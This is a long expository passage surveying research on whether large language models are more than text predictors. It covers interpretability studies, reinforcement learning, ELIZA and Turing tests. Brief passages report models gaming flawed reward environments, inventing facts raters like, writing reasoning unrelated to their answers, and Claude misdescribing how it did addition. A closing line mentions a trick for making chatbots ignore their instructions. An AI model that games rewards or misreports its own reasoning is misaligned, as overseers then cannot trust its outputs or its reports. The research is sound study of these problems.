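LLM predictions match those from word counts on a large share of ordinary text, but this is weak evidence of a shared method, because much of that text is easy to predict. A person playing Shannon's guessing game would also match the counts after "born in Trinity Col". Researchers have to look inside a network to find out how it gets its answers.

### A network that tracks a game board

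Li, Hopkins and colleagues did this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Every move has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, represented by 60 arbitrary tokens (the four squares in the centre are full from the start). The network was given no information about the rules, the colours or the shape of the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, down from 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible,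 still erred only 0.02% of the time.

The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that used the network's internal numbers to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, while similar probes misclassified about 26% on an untrained copy of the network. Most of the information therefore came from what Othello-GPT had learned rather than from the probe.

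Information can be present in a network without affecting its output, so the researchers also altered it:

1. They ran Othello-GPT on an unfinished game and stopped partway through its layers.
2. They adjusted the vector for the latest move until the probe reported a changed board, for example with one white disc turned black. They repeated this in the later layers, which would otherwise have partly restored the old board.
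3. They let the network finish and compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the changed board.

Judged by the changed board, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the adjustment and 0.12 with it. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can produce. Millière and Buckner explain that this step shows the internal board helps cause the predictions. Othello-GPT had learned a world model, though the world was very small, whereas an n-gram table has no internal board to edit.

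A simpler type of probe, which only adds up weighted numbers, had failed on at least 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why by showing that the network records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Simple probes can read the board when discs are labeled this way, and adding a vector to the network's activations is enough to change the owner it records for a disc. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and found that they learned very similar board features.

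### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Othello is far simpler than the world that people write about. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Single neurons in an LLM often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers replaced part of the network with a trained substitute that uses 30 million "features" in place of neurons. A feature is an internal signal that tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". The researchers could then trace how some features strengthen or weaken others on the way to the next word. Because the substitute is only an approximation, they checked their findings by suppressing or adding features in Claude itself.

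Researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". Claude also used a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" at the same time as this two-step inference.

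The best-known example is a rhyming couplet. The researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to improvise until the last word and then pick something that rhymed and made sense. Instead they found this:

1. Features for the sound of "grab it" activate features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". This happens at the line break, before Claude has written any of the second line.
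2. Partway through the line, the "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which make the word "like" more probable.
3. At the end of the line, the "rabbit" features make "rabbit" itself more probable.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the middle of the line changed along with the ending. Adding a feature for "green" from another poem produced a line that ended in "green". This had an effect only at the line break. Across 25 randomly chosen poems, Claude ended the line with the added word 70% of the time.

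Training on next-token prediction can produce such a plan, because attention lets later tokens use vectors computed at earlier ones. So when the model predicts a rhyme badly, training also adjusts what the model computes at the line break. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some of the plans or Claude doesn't always make one.

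Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these experiments on Claude, so Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) developed a simpler test in *What's the plan?* and applied it to 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal vectors at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference to the model's vectors as it read a new line. In most models, the next line then rhymed with "pain" about as often as the model normally produced a rhyme.

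To test whether the earlier words led up to the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. For example, Gemma 2 wrote that a brick house had stood for years, "enduring every trick". When the researchers steered it towards the other rhyme, it favoured "enduring sun and rain". In a similar test with questions, steering a model from "eye" towards "heart" made it write "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun.

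Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models, though weaker in small ones. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui are more cautious. Using probes, they could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, and more clearly in larger ones. But when they swapped the internal activity there, they found that only Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters depended on it.

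The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by altering the last word of the first line, but altering the line break had a strong effect in only two Gemma models, including the same Gemma 3. Altering the last word is weaker evidence of planning, because it may only change the sound the model looks back at when it produces the rhyme. The evidence that smaller models plan therefore comes mainly from the changed words in the middle of the line.

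### Adding numbers and breaking lines

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, rather than the method children learn at school. One path produces a rough estimate of the sum, somewhere near 92. The other deals only with the last digits, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these results give the correct answer, 95, which is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

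When researchers asked Claude how it had solved an addition problem, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Claude had learned this explanation from people's writing, but it had learned to do addition separately, as training adjusted its parameters to predict the right numbers. A chatbot's description of how it reached an answer is therefore poor evidence of the method it used.

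The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one, Claude had to predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. *Polymer* publishes one volume a year and began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, Claude predicted 1998. It was adding, although the text contained no plus sign and never mentioned 1959. An n-gram model could predict 1995 only from other references with matching words and numbers.

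Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how the same model predicts line breaks, which is where the spiral patterns that Alexander mentions come from. Many old documents start a new line before the text exceeds a fixed width. Predicting these breaks is awkward for an LLM because its input consists of tokens, not letters. In one example, the lines had room for 50 characters, the current line had 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needed ten with its space and full stop. Claude correctly predicted a line break, as follows:

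1. Several attention heads together estimate how many characters the current line contains, based on the lengths of its tokens.
2. Other heads estimate the width of the earlier lines in a similar way.
3. A further group compares the two estimates to find out how much room is left.
4. Later layers compare this with the length of the word Claude is about to write.

The researchers could change Claude's prediction about the line break by replacing its internal count of 42 with another number. When they removed the count, its predictions of line breaks got much worse, while its other predictions hardly changed.

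Claude learned to count characters from next-token prediction, without anyone programming it to. Counting characters to see whether a word will fit is very different from looking up which word usually comes next, so the example is evidence about how LLMs choose words. It isn't evidence that they are intelligent, since nobody calls a word processor intelligent for doing the same job with a few lines of code.

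### Where the learned methods break down

A model can have its own methods for a task without having a general rule. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined arithmetic in several open models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and found what they called a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. Particular neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers. For 226 − 68, one neuron might favour all answers between 150 and 180, and another all answers that end in 8. Each makes the right answer slightly more probable, and together they usually make 158 the most probable token.

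This fits Anthropic's finding that Claude combines a rough estimate with a rule about last digits to get 95. The heuristics deal with quantities, so they are not n-gram counts. But unlike the school method, which works for numbers of any length, a collection of heuristics may fail on numbers larger than the ones it developed to handle.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes "grokking", which sometimes happens during training. For a long time the network seems only to memorise its examples, and then it suddenly starts to solve new ones. A researcher discovered this after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. When the network starts to solve new examples, its internal complexity usually falls, which suggests that it has replaced many memorised cases with something more compact.

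Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed that a model can predict well without having learned an accurate map. In 2024 they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models almost always proposed turns that were possible on the real streets, but they often failed to treat different routes to the same intersection as leading to the same place, which anyone with a map would do. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the models' directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which ran over others. Closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%, according to Vafa.

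A system with a world model, as Chen and colleagues define it, should handle a change such as a closed street, and these models handled such changes badly. Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello networks. One trained on random games had a coherent model of the board, but one trained on championship games did not, probably because experts' games omit many of the positions that result from bad moves. What a network learns therefore depends on both the task and how much of the network's world the training data cover.

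In 2025 Vafa and others trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions well. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and looked for a formula that fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The transformer's answers instead fitted a different, meaningless formula for each sample of solar systems. Johannes Kepler likewise described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them. The result counts against the strong reading of Sutskever's argument, that a system that predicts data well enough must have found the process that produced them.

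These networks' failures show that accurate predictions alone aren't enough to infer a coherent world model. But the networks learned from a single kind of data, so an LLM that has read atlases and physics textbooks might not fail in the same way.

### What probes and interventions can establish

A probe can work out a fact from a network's internal numbers even if the network doesn't use that fact. Ma and Rui, for example, could read the rhyme in models that didn't depend on it. A powerful probe may also work out much of the answer itself, so Li and colleagues compared theirs with probes of an untrained network.

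A failed probe proves little, because it may test for the wrong thing, as the simple probes for black and white discs did. Even a successful probe can give a false picture of how a network stores information. Gurnee and colleagues predicted the number of characters in a line of text very accurately with a probe that assumed the model stored the number on a straight scale. The model actually represents the number as a position on a twisting curve in six dimensions.

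Interventions are better evidence, because they show that changing an internal signal changes the output. But researchers often have to push the signal far beyond its normal strength. In an experiment that Beckmann and Queloz describe, Anthropic's researchers set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in an earlier Claude model to ten times its usual maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model wrote that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature can control what the model writes, but it doesn't show how much the feature contributes to an ordinary conversation about San Francisco. Suppressing a feature that is already active, as in the "rabbit" experiment, is more informative about normal behaviour.

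The hardest problem is that researchers publish the cases they can explain. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those explanations covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their examples show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how much of Claude's everyday output comes from them rather than from simpler associations.

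### What remains of the continuity claim

LLMs do some things that n-gram models don't, so defenders of the continuity claim can no longer argue that the two differ only in scale. An n-gram model is a table of word counts, which contains no board that researchers can edit and no rhyme, chosen in advance, that shapes the words before it. The Othello board and the character count both meet the previous section's standard for a difference in kind, because a short description of each predicts what the network will do in unfamiliar cases.

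The claim does hold for part of what LLMs do. They memorise passages, learn which words tend to follow which, and use shortcuts even where they also have a better method, as with Dallas and Austin. Beckmann and Queloz therefore recommend asking which mechanisms a model uses for a particular task, instead of looking for one verdict on all LLMs.

Planned rhymes and approximate sums are, in a broad sense, more complicated statistical patterns, as a defender of the autocomplete view can also point out, but that doesn't make LLMs similar to a phone keyboard. The more serious form of the claim is the interpolation view, that LLMs become unreliable far from their training data. The Manhattan maps show that this can happen even when nearly every prediction is right.

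None of these studies traces how a current frontier model finds a proof. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, and the largest model that Maar and colleagues tested has 32 billion parameters. Maar and colleagues also found that instruction-trained models generally rhymed better and showed more signs of planning than their base versions, so the difference between an LLM and autocomplete may not come only from pretraining.

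## Whether later training makes a model more than a text predictor

In 2026 Kelsey Piper, writing in the magazine The Argument, asked the base version of GPT-2 who was president in 1880. GPT-2 continued the question as if it were the start of a sentence, describing an unnamed president who resigned under fire and entered Congress in 1887, though no American president had resigned by then. When Piper added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 continued with a story about a Mrs. Taylor and an old letter. A current chatbot given the same instruction wrote a poem that correctly named Rutherford B. Hayes in its first line.

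Piper concludes that almost all the intelligent behaviour in chatbots comes from what developers do after building a next-token predictor. As further evidence, Piper notes that a chatbot can write grammatical English that is as surprising as possible, which seems odd for a machine that only produces the most likely word. But a very good predictor could do this too, because surprising text is a likely continuation of a request for it.

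The demonstration also compares models that differ in size as well as training. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, as Piper admits, so the chatbot's advantage comes partly from its size. A larger base model will often answer the same question if the prompt is laid out like a quiz, with "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it. GPT-4 allows a fairer comparison, because OpenAI tested it before and after training on human preferences. According to *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, a 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, the base model scored 90% on a college-level microeconomics exam and the later version scored 77%, but the two did about equally well across a wide range of tests. At that time, the later training had made GPT-4 much easier to use but had not increased its knowledge.

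That fits the reader's comment to Piper that almost all the information in an LLM is already in the base model. Raschka similarly says that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. But Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that post-training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a separate layer on top, so nobody can remove it to recover the original predictor. How much post-training changes the model depends on what developers train it to do.

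### From imitation to reward

In pretraining, a model gets a better score when its predictions match what people wrote. Training on instructions paired with good responses uses the same objective and changes only the text.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces the text-prediction objective. According to The New Atlantis, developers first use people's choices between pairs of responses to train a second network, the reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce responses with high predicted scores.

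Later training rewards the model for writing what raters approve of, which isn't always what is true, instead of what someone on the internet would have written. Raters tend to prefer longer answers, and training on their choices can make a model wordy or lead it to invent facts that a user would like to hear.

Some tasks need no raters because a program can check the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says this is one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. For mathematics, the reward can be as simple as the one in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which is 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't.

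Suppose a shop raises the price of a 100-euro coat by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. The coat now costs 96 euros, since 20% of 120 is 24, but many people say 100. Suppose also that 60% of the people who answered this problem online wrote "100" and 40% wrote "96", and that each answer is one token. The table compares a model whose probabilities match these percentages exactly with one that nearly always answers "96".

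| Model | Probability of "96" | Probability of "100" | Prediction loss in bits | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches what people wrote | 40% | 60% | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Nearly always right | 99% | 1% | 3.99 | 0.99 |

The second model is far better at solving the problem but far worse at predicting the text. The two objectives therefore conflict wherever people often make mistakes. They conflict less when the context makes a correct answer more likely. After the heading "Answer key", for example, a good text predictor should also favour 96, because answer keys are usually right.

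To train on the coat problem, a program might have the model write eight solutions. If three end in 96, it makes the tokens in those three more likely and the tokens in the other five less likely. Nobody shows the model how to work out the answer, so it can learn a method that no one wrote down. It can also write reasoning that has little to do with its answer, because the reward depends only on the last line. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested for this, partly by checking whether a second model could identify the answer from the reasoning alone. It concluded that rewarding answers isn't enough to make the written reasoning either checkable or important to the result. Earlier, OpenAI had people grade each step, and The New Atlantis reports that this produced a model that was better at math than rewarding correct answers did.

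### When the output is an action

Researchers in reinforcement learning call a model a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

Chess shows how later training can change the role of a model's probabilities. A network trained on human games forecasts how likely players are to make each legal move. If it gives a knight move 35%, players in such positions should make that move about 35% of the time. If the network then plays millions of games and training rewards it for winning, it still produces a probability for every move, but these probabilities no longer forecast a player's move. They only determine what the network does next. Calling them predictions describes their form but leaves out that training selected them for winning.

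The same applies to a chatbot that acts through tools. While Piper was writing the article, Claude was modifying a video game for Piper. The game crashed, and Piper mentioned that a screenshot of the error was on the desktop. Claude found the latest screenshot, read the message and changed the code, and the game worked. Claude produced the instruction for each action as text in a set format. A program carried out the instruction and added the result to the model's context, and the model then produced the next instruction. Lin writes that such a loop can work as a controller that makes decisions, even though each call to the model is still next-token prediction.

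Calling a model a "policy" does little to show that it is more than a text predictor. A thermostat also follows a policy, as would a phone keyboard that accepted its own suggestions. How well the policy performs, and in how many kinds of situation, is what matters.

A model that imitates people copies their mistakes, but training on rewards also introduces failures that the model did not copy from the internet. If the scoring program is faulty, the model can learn whatever behaviour that program happens to reward. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic uses thousands of environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents in which its models behaved in ways people did not intend.

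### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

A model that solves more problems after reinforcement learning may have learned something new, or it may now do reliably what it used to do occasionally. To find out which, researchers let the versions from before and after training try each problem many times, and count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 1%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90% of its attempts and never solves B. The average share of the two problems solved is as follows:

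| Model | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in real models. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that standard reinforcement learning often raised the success rate on a single attempt, but didn't widen the range of problems a model could solve with many attempts and sometimes narrowed it. The training method helps explain why. If all eight solutions to a problem are wrong, they all get a reward of 0, so training can't favour one over another and the model learns nothing from the problems that could teach it most. The 2026 paper argues that a curriculum, which controls the problems a model practises on as it improves, can overcome this limit.

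If a base model already has the abilities, it should be possible to bring them out without further training. Karan and Du tried this in 2025 by changing how they sampled from base models. They raised the probability of each complete solution to a power, such as 4, so that a solution 1.5 times as probable as another became about five times as probable. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems, they reported results close to those of reinforcement learning.

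*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the comparison and found a large gap. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model, the new sampling method raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On 120 harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the sampling method brought no consistent gain. The researchers limited every answer to 8,192 tokens, and the sampling method more often failed to reach a final answer within that limit.

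They then looked for the source of the improvement by running the base model and its trained version side by side. When the two models' top choices for the next token differed, the program used the trained model's choice. The base model wrote the rest of the text. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model.

| Who writes the solution | AIME problems solved on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
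| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice wherever the two disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The word "Alright", with which the trained model usually opens, produced about a third of the improvement. Because the word contains no mathematics, that part of the gain must come from abilities the base model already had. The word probably steers the base model towards text in which people work through problems carefully.

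The other borrowed tokens are harder to interpret. The base model wrote 96% of each solution, so it can carry out most of the steps. But it may not be able to make the remaining decisions alone, just as a club player may win with a grandmaster's advice on two moves without being able to find those moves. The base model's own top choices at the same points helped much less, so the gain depended on decisions that it would not normally make. Those decisions also affected the text that followed, nearly doubling the average length of a solution.

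With 16 attempts per problem, the base model still trailed the trained model, solving 30% of the AIME problems compared with 40%. With 256 attempts, a mixture of the two solved 67.5% and the trained model 61.4%. This supports the finding that reinforcement learning makes a model's output somewhat less varied, because the mixture kept more of the base model's range while making most of the same key decisions as the trained model.

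Tests that allow many attempts can overstate what base models can already solve, because some correct answers may be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 256 times would hit the right one about 23% of the time.

The line between drawing out an ability and adding one is also unclear. A base model gives every possible text some nonzero probability, so in some sense it can already produce every correct proof. If it finds a solution once in ten attempts, reinforcement learning that makes it succeed every time has mostly drawn out an existing ability. But if it would need 10³⁰⁰ attempts, training that makes the solution routine has added an ability in any sense that matters. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, which used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, a good part of the gain came from drawing out existing abilities.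 Those experiments can't show whether the same is true of the much larger models that have proved open conjectures.

### Better scores without better prediction

For large commercial models, the best public evidence is indirect. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Two models with the same loss therefore started out equally good at predicting text, and any difference in their later scores has to come from something else. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

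| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but both reasoning models scored higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's record that, apart from GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models implies that only about half of their progress came from something other than better prediction.

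These figures support a weaker form of Piper's claim, that much of the recent improvement in chatbots came after pretraining. They don't show that most of a chatbot's intelligence comes from later training, because all these models began with an expensive base model, and GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by ten points with a better base model. They also don't distinguish new abilities from old ones made reliable, since either would raise a benchmark score.

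Overfeed.news reports Pachocki as saying that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce perplexity. This is partly a result of how OpenAI measures perplexity. It uses a fixed sample of code, in which no chain of reasoning comes between one token and the next.

Even if a model reasoned before every token, its predictions would probably improve little. Reasoning makes only a tiny share of tokens much easier to predict, such as the culprit's name in a detective novel. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about things like what a programmer chose to call a variable, which reasoning often can't determine.

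So a model can get much better at solving problems while its measured ability to predict text stays the same. This counts against the view that a chatbot's better answers are simply better autocomplete.

### Traces of prediction

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *Embers of autoregression* that LLMs' origin in text prediction still affects how they perform after later training, which suggests that this training has not turned them into something entirely different. ("Autoregression" means predicting each item in a sequence from the ones before it.) They tested five LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on 11 tasks in which the right answer follows from a rule. How common the answer is as text should make no difference to someone who applies the rule.

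One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "dog" becomes "qbt". GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it wasn't.

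The frequency of the task also mattered. A shift of 13 appears in internet text over 100 times as often as a shift of 12, and GPT-4 did well with the first and badly with the second, although they are equally difficult. It could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it struggled with a similar formula that has no common use. Its accuracy with Pig Latin, a children's word game, was 42% for the most common version and 23% for a rare one.

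McCoy and colleagues compare these weaknesses to human back pain, which people get because they walk upright on spines that evolved for walking on four legs. The researchers claim only that improbable cases are harder for LLMs, not that LLMs can't do the tasks, and most of their prompts didn't ask for step-by-step work. They analysed only next-word prediction because it takes up most of training. But the chatbots they tested had also been through post-training, so the results show that post-training had not removed the effect.

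This is better evidence for the continuity claim than the fact that LLMs output token probabilities, because it concerns what LLMs can do. It is also what we would expect if the interpolation view were right. But a model that only continued text in the most likely way would almost never decode an improbable sentence, and GPT-4 sometimes did. Its answers seem to have reflected both the rule and a bias toward familiar text.

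Later in 2024 the same researchers gave such tasks to the reasoning model o1. It did much better than earlier models in many cases, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the answer or the task was a probable one. OpenAI has released several generations of models since o1. A higher score from a newer model wouldn't by itself show that probability no longer affects performance, because the model might decode every sentence correctly and still need more reasoning for the improbable ones.

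## How fluent writing influences people's judgments of machines

Most people who use a chatbot see only what it writes, and they tend to judge it as they would judge a person who wrote the same thing. Until recently this was safe, because only people could write a fitting answer to an unexpected question. People who can do that usually have other skills too, such as remembering what was said and following an argument.

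*The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, objects to Turing's proposal on the grounds that we accept other people as thinkers on sight, without waiting for their answers. We learn from a friend's letter what the friend is thinking, but we already knew that the friend could think. When the writer is a machine, we also have to judge from the text whether it can think.

In March 2026 Margaret Mitchell, who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot", described the inference the phrase was meant to expose: LLMs produce fluent language, people associate fluent language with intelligence, and so LLMs are intelligent. Mitchell correctly calls this a logical error. As with Maudlin's fake apples, a familiar sign is weaker evidence once engineers have set out to produce it. Whether LLMs are intelligent remains open, and answering that question requires other evidence.

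### How ELIZA answered

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT between 1964 and 1966. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns patients' remarks back into questions. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explains the method with the sentence "It seems that you hate me":

1. The program scans the sentence for keywords and finds "you".
2. It tries the patterns stored under that keyword. One of them is (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words. It fits any sentence that ends in "me" and has "you" somewhere before it, and it splits this one into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
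3. A second rule, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), inserts the third part into a stock phrase and drops the first.
4. The program prints "What makes you think I hate you".

The rule does not use the meaning of "hate". Given "It seems that you glorp me", it produces "What makes you think I glorp you".

Other rules made the conversation less mechanical. Some keywords took priority over others, so "I know everybody laughed at me" triggered a question about whom in particular the user had in mind. In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user eventually types just "Bullies", and ELIZA responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with the user's boyfriend, who came up near the start. "Bullies" matched no keyword, and in such cases the program could fall back on an earlier remark that contained the word "my", which made the reply look like a therapist's insight.

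The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 keywords. The published sample conversation was also close to the program's actual output. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how researchers recovered the original code and ran it with a corrected copy of the 1966 script. The program's replies matched the sample conversation except in two places.

Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without looking stupid. If you mention a long boat ride and a psychiatrist says, "Tell me about boats", you assume that the psychiatrist knows what boats are and has a reason for asking. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA, and Weizenbaum pointed out that they had supplied the knowledge and insight they found in its replies.

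Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that students and colleagues told it about problems in their lives, and still felt close to it even after Weizenbaum explained how it worked. His secretary, who had watched him build it for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. People now call this tendency to see a mind behind simple replies the ELIZA effect.

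ELIZA gave people the impression that it understood them, although it had no training data, calculated no probabilities and predicted nothing. That impression therefore did not begin with language models, which weakens any argument that relies on it. This doesn't show that later chatbots also lack understanding. Anyone who has read ELIZA's script can work out its next reply by hand, but knowing that an LLM predicts tokens doesn't let anyone work out what it will say next.

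### Dennett on searching and casual conversation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought conversation could still be useful evidence, even if a few dozen keywords can produce this impression. In *Can Machines Think?* (Dennett, 2004), an essay that dates from a 1984 conference, he argues that people underestimate the difficulty of Turing's test by orders of magnitude because they don't imagine what a determined judge could ask.

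One of his examples comes from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. A judge types that a committee denied a group a parade permit because they advocated violence, and asks who "they" were. Grammar allows either answer, so choosing the group requires knowing something about committees, marches and why permits are refused. If "advocated" becomes "feared", the answer changes to the committee. A judge can invent such questions on any subject, and a machine's builders can't prepare a reply to each. A modest number of good answers is therefore evidence of much broader ability, provided the judge chooses the questions freely and tries to find gaps.

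*Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986) summarises Dennett's conclusions that the unrestricted Turing test is strong enough if people use it well, but that weakened versions of it are widespread. Dennett illustrated the difference with a test for great cities, in which a city counts as great if, on any given day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. The test works because cities with all four normally have much else. But a small town could pass by hiring some musicians, a few athletes and one cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt, while lacking nearly everything else that great cities have.

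Casual conversation can mislead people about a machine because they check for only a few signs of understanding. ELIZA supplied the signs of an attentive listener that its users happened to check, but more varied and demanding questions would soon have revealed its limits.

Robert French went further than Dennett, arguing in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000) that no computer could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world as people do. He would ask questions that draw on associations people form over a lifetime without noticing. In an earlier paper, he suggested having the judge ask how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal. Most people have an immediate opinion, though they have never read anything on the matter. French was writing before anyone had trained a network on trillions of words, which contain many traces of such associations. His claim is hard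 to assess from the Turing tests researchers have run, because few judges asked such questions.

### Turing tests with language models

Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. The programs of that time did not come close to meeting this prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that simple questions exposed every entrant in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots.

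Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, at the University of California San Diego, have since run a series of tests with LLMs, each with ELIZA as a baseline. In the first two, a judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was a person. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) used a public online game, and *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) used a controlled experiment with five-minute conversations.

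Their 2025 test followed Turing's design more closely. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. If judges could not tell the two apart, they would pick the program half the time. Some of the models first received a persona prompt, an instruction to write as a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that judges picked GPT-4.5 with this prompt as the human 73% of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with the same prompt 56% of the time.

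| Test | ELIZA taken for human | Most successful LLM | Real people taken for human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, one partner | 22% | 49.7% (GPT-4) | 66% |
| 2024, one partner | 22% | 54% (GPT-4) | 67% |
| 2025, two partners at once | 23% | 73% (GPT-4.5 with persona) | 27% when paired with that model |

GPT-4.5 plainly passed this version of the test, but without the persona prompt, judges picked it as the human only 36% of the time. The prompt doubled that rate without changing the model's parameters or teaching it any facts or methods, so the judges must have been responding mostly to its manner. Keeping up a character for five minutes does take skill. GPT-4.5 used the prompt better than LLaMa did, and ELIZA couldn't follow such a prompt at all. But this is acting skill, which is a small part of what people mean by intelligence.

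In the 2023 game, Jones and Bergen found that judges mainly cited linguistic style (35%) and social and emotional traits (27%) as reasons for their decisions. In 2025, most judges made small talk or asked about their partner's day. Judges were more accurate when they said something bizarre or tried a known trick for making a chatbot ignore its instructions.

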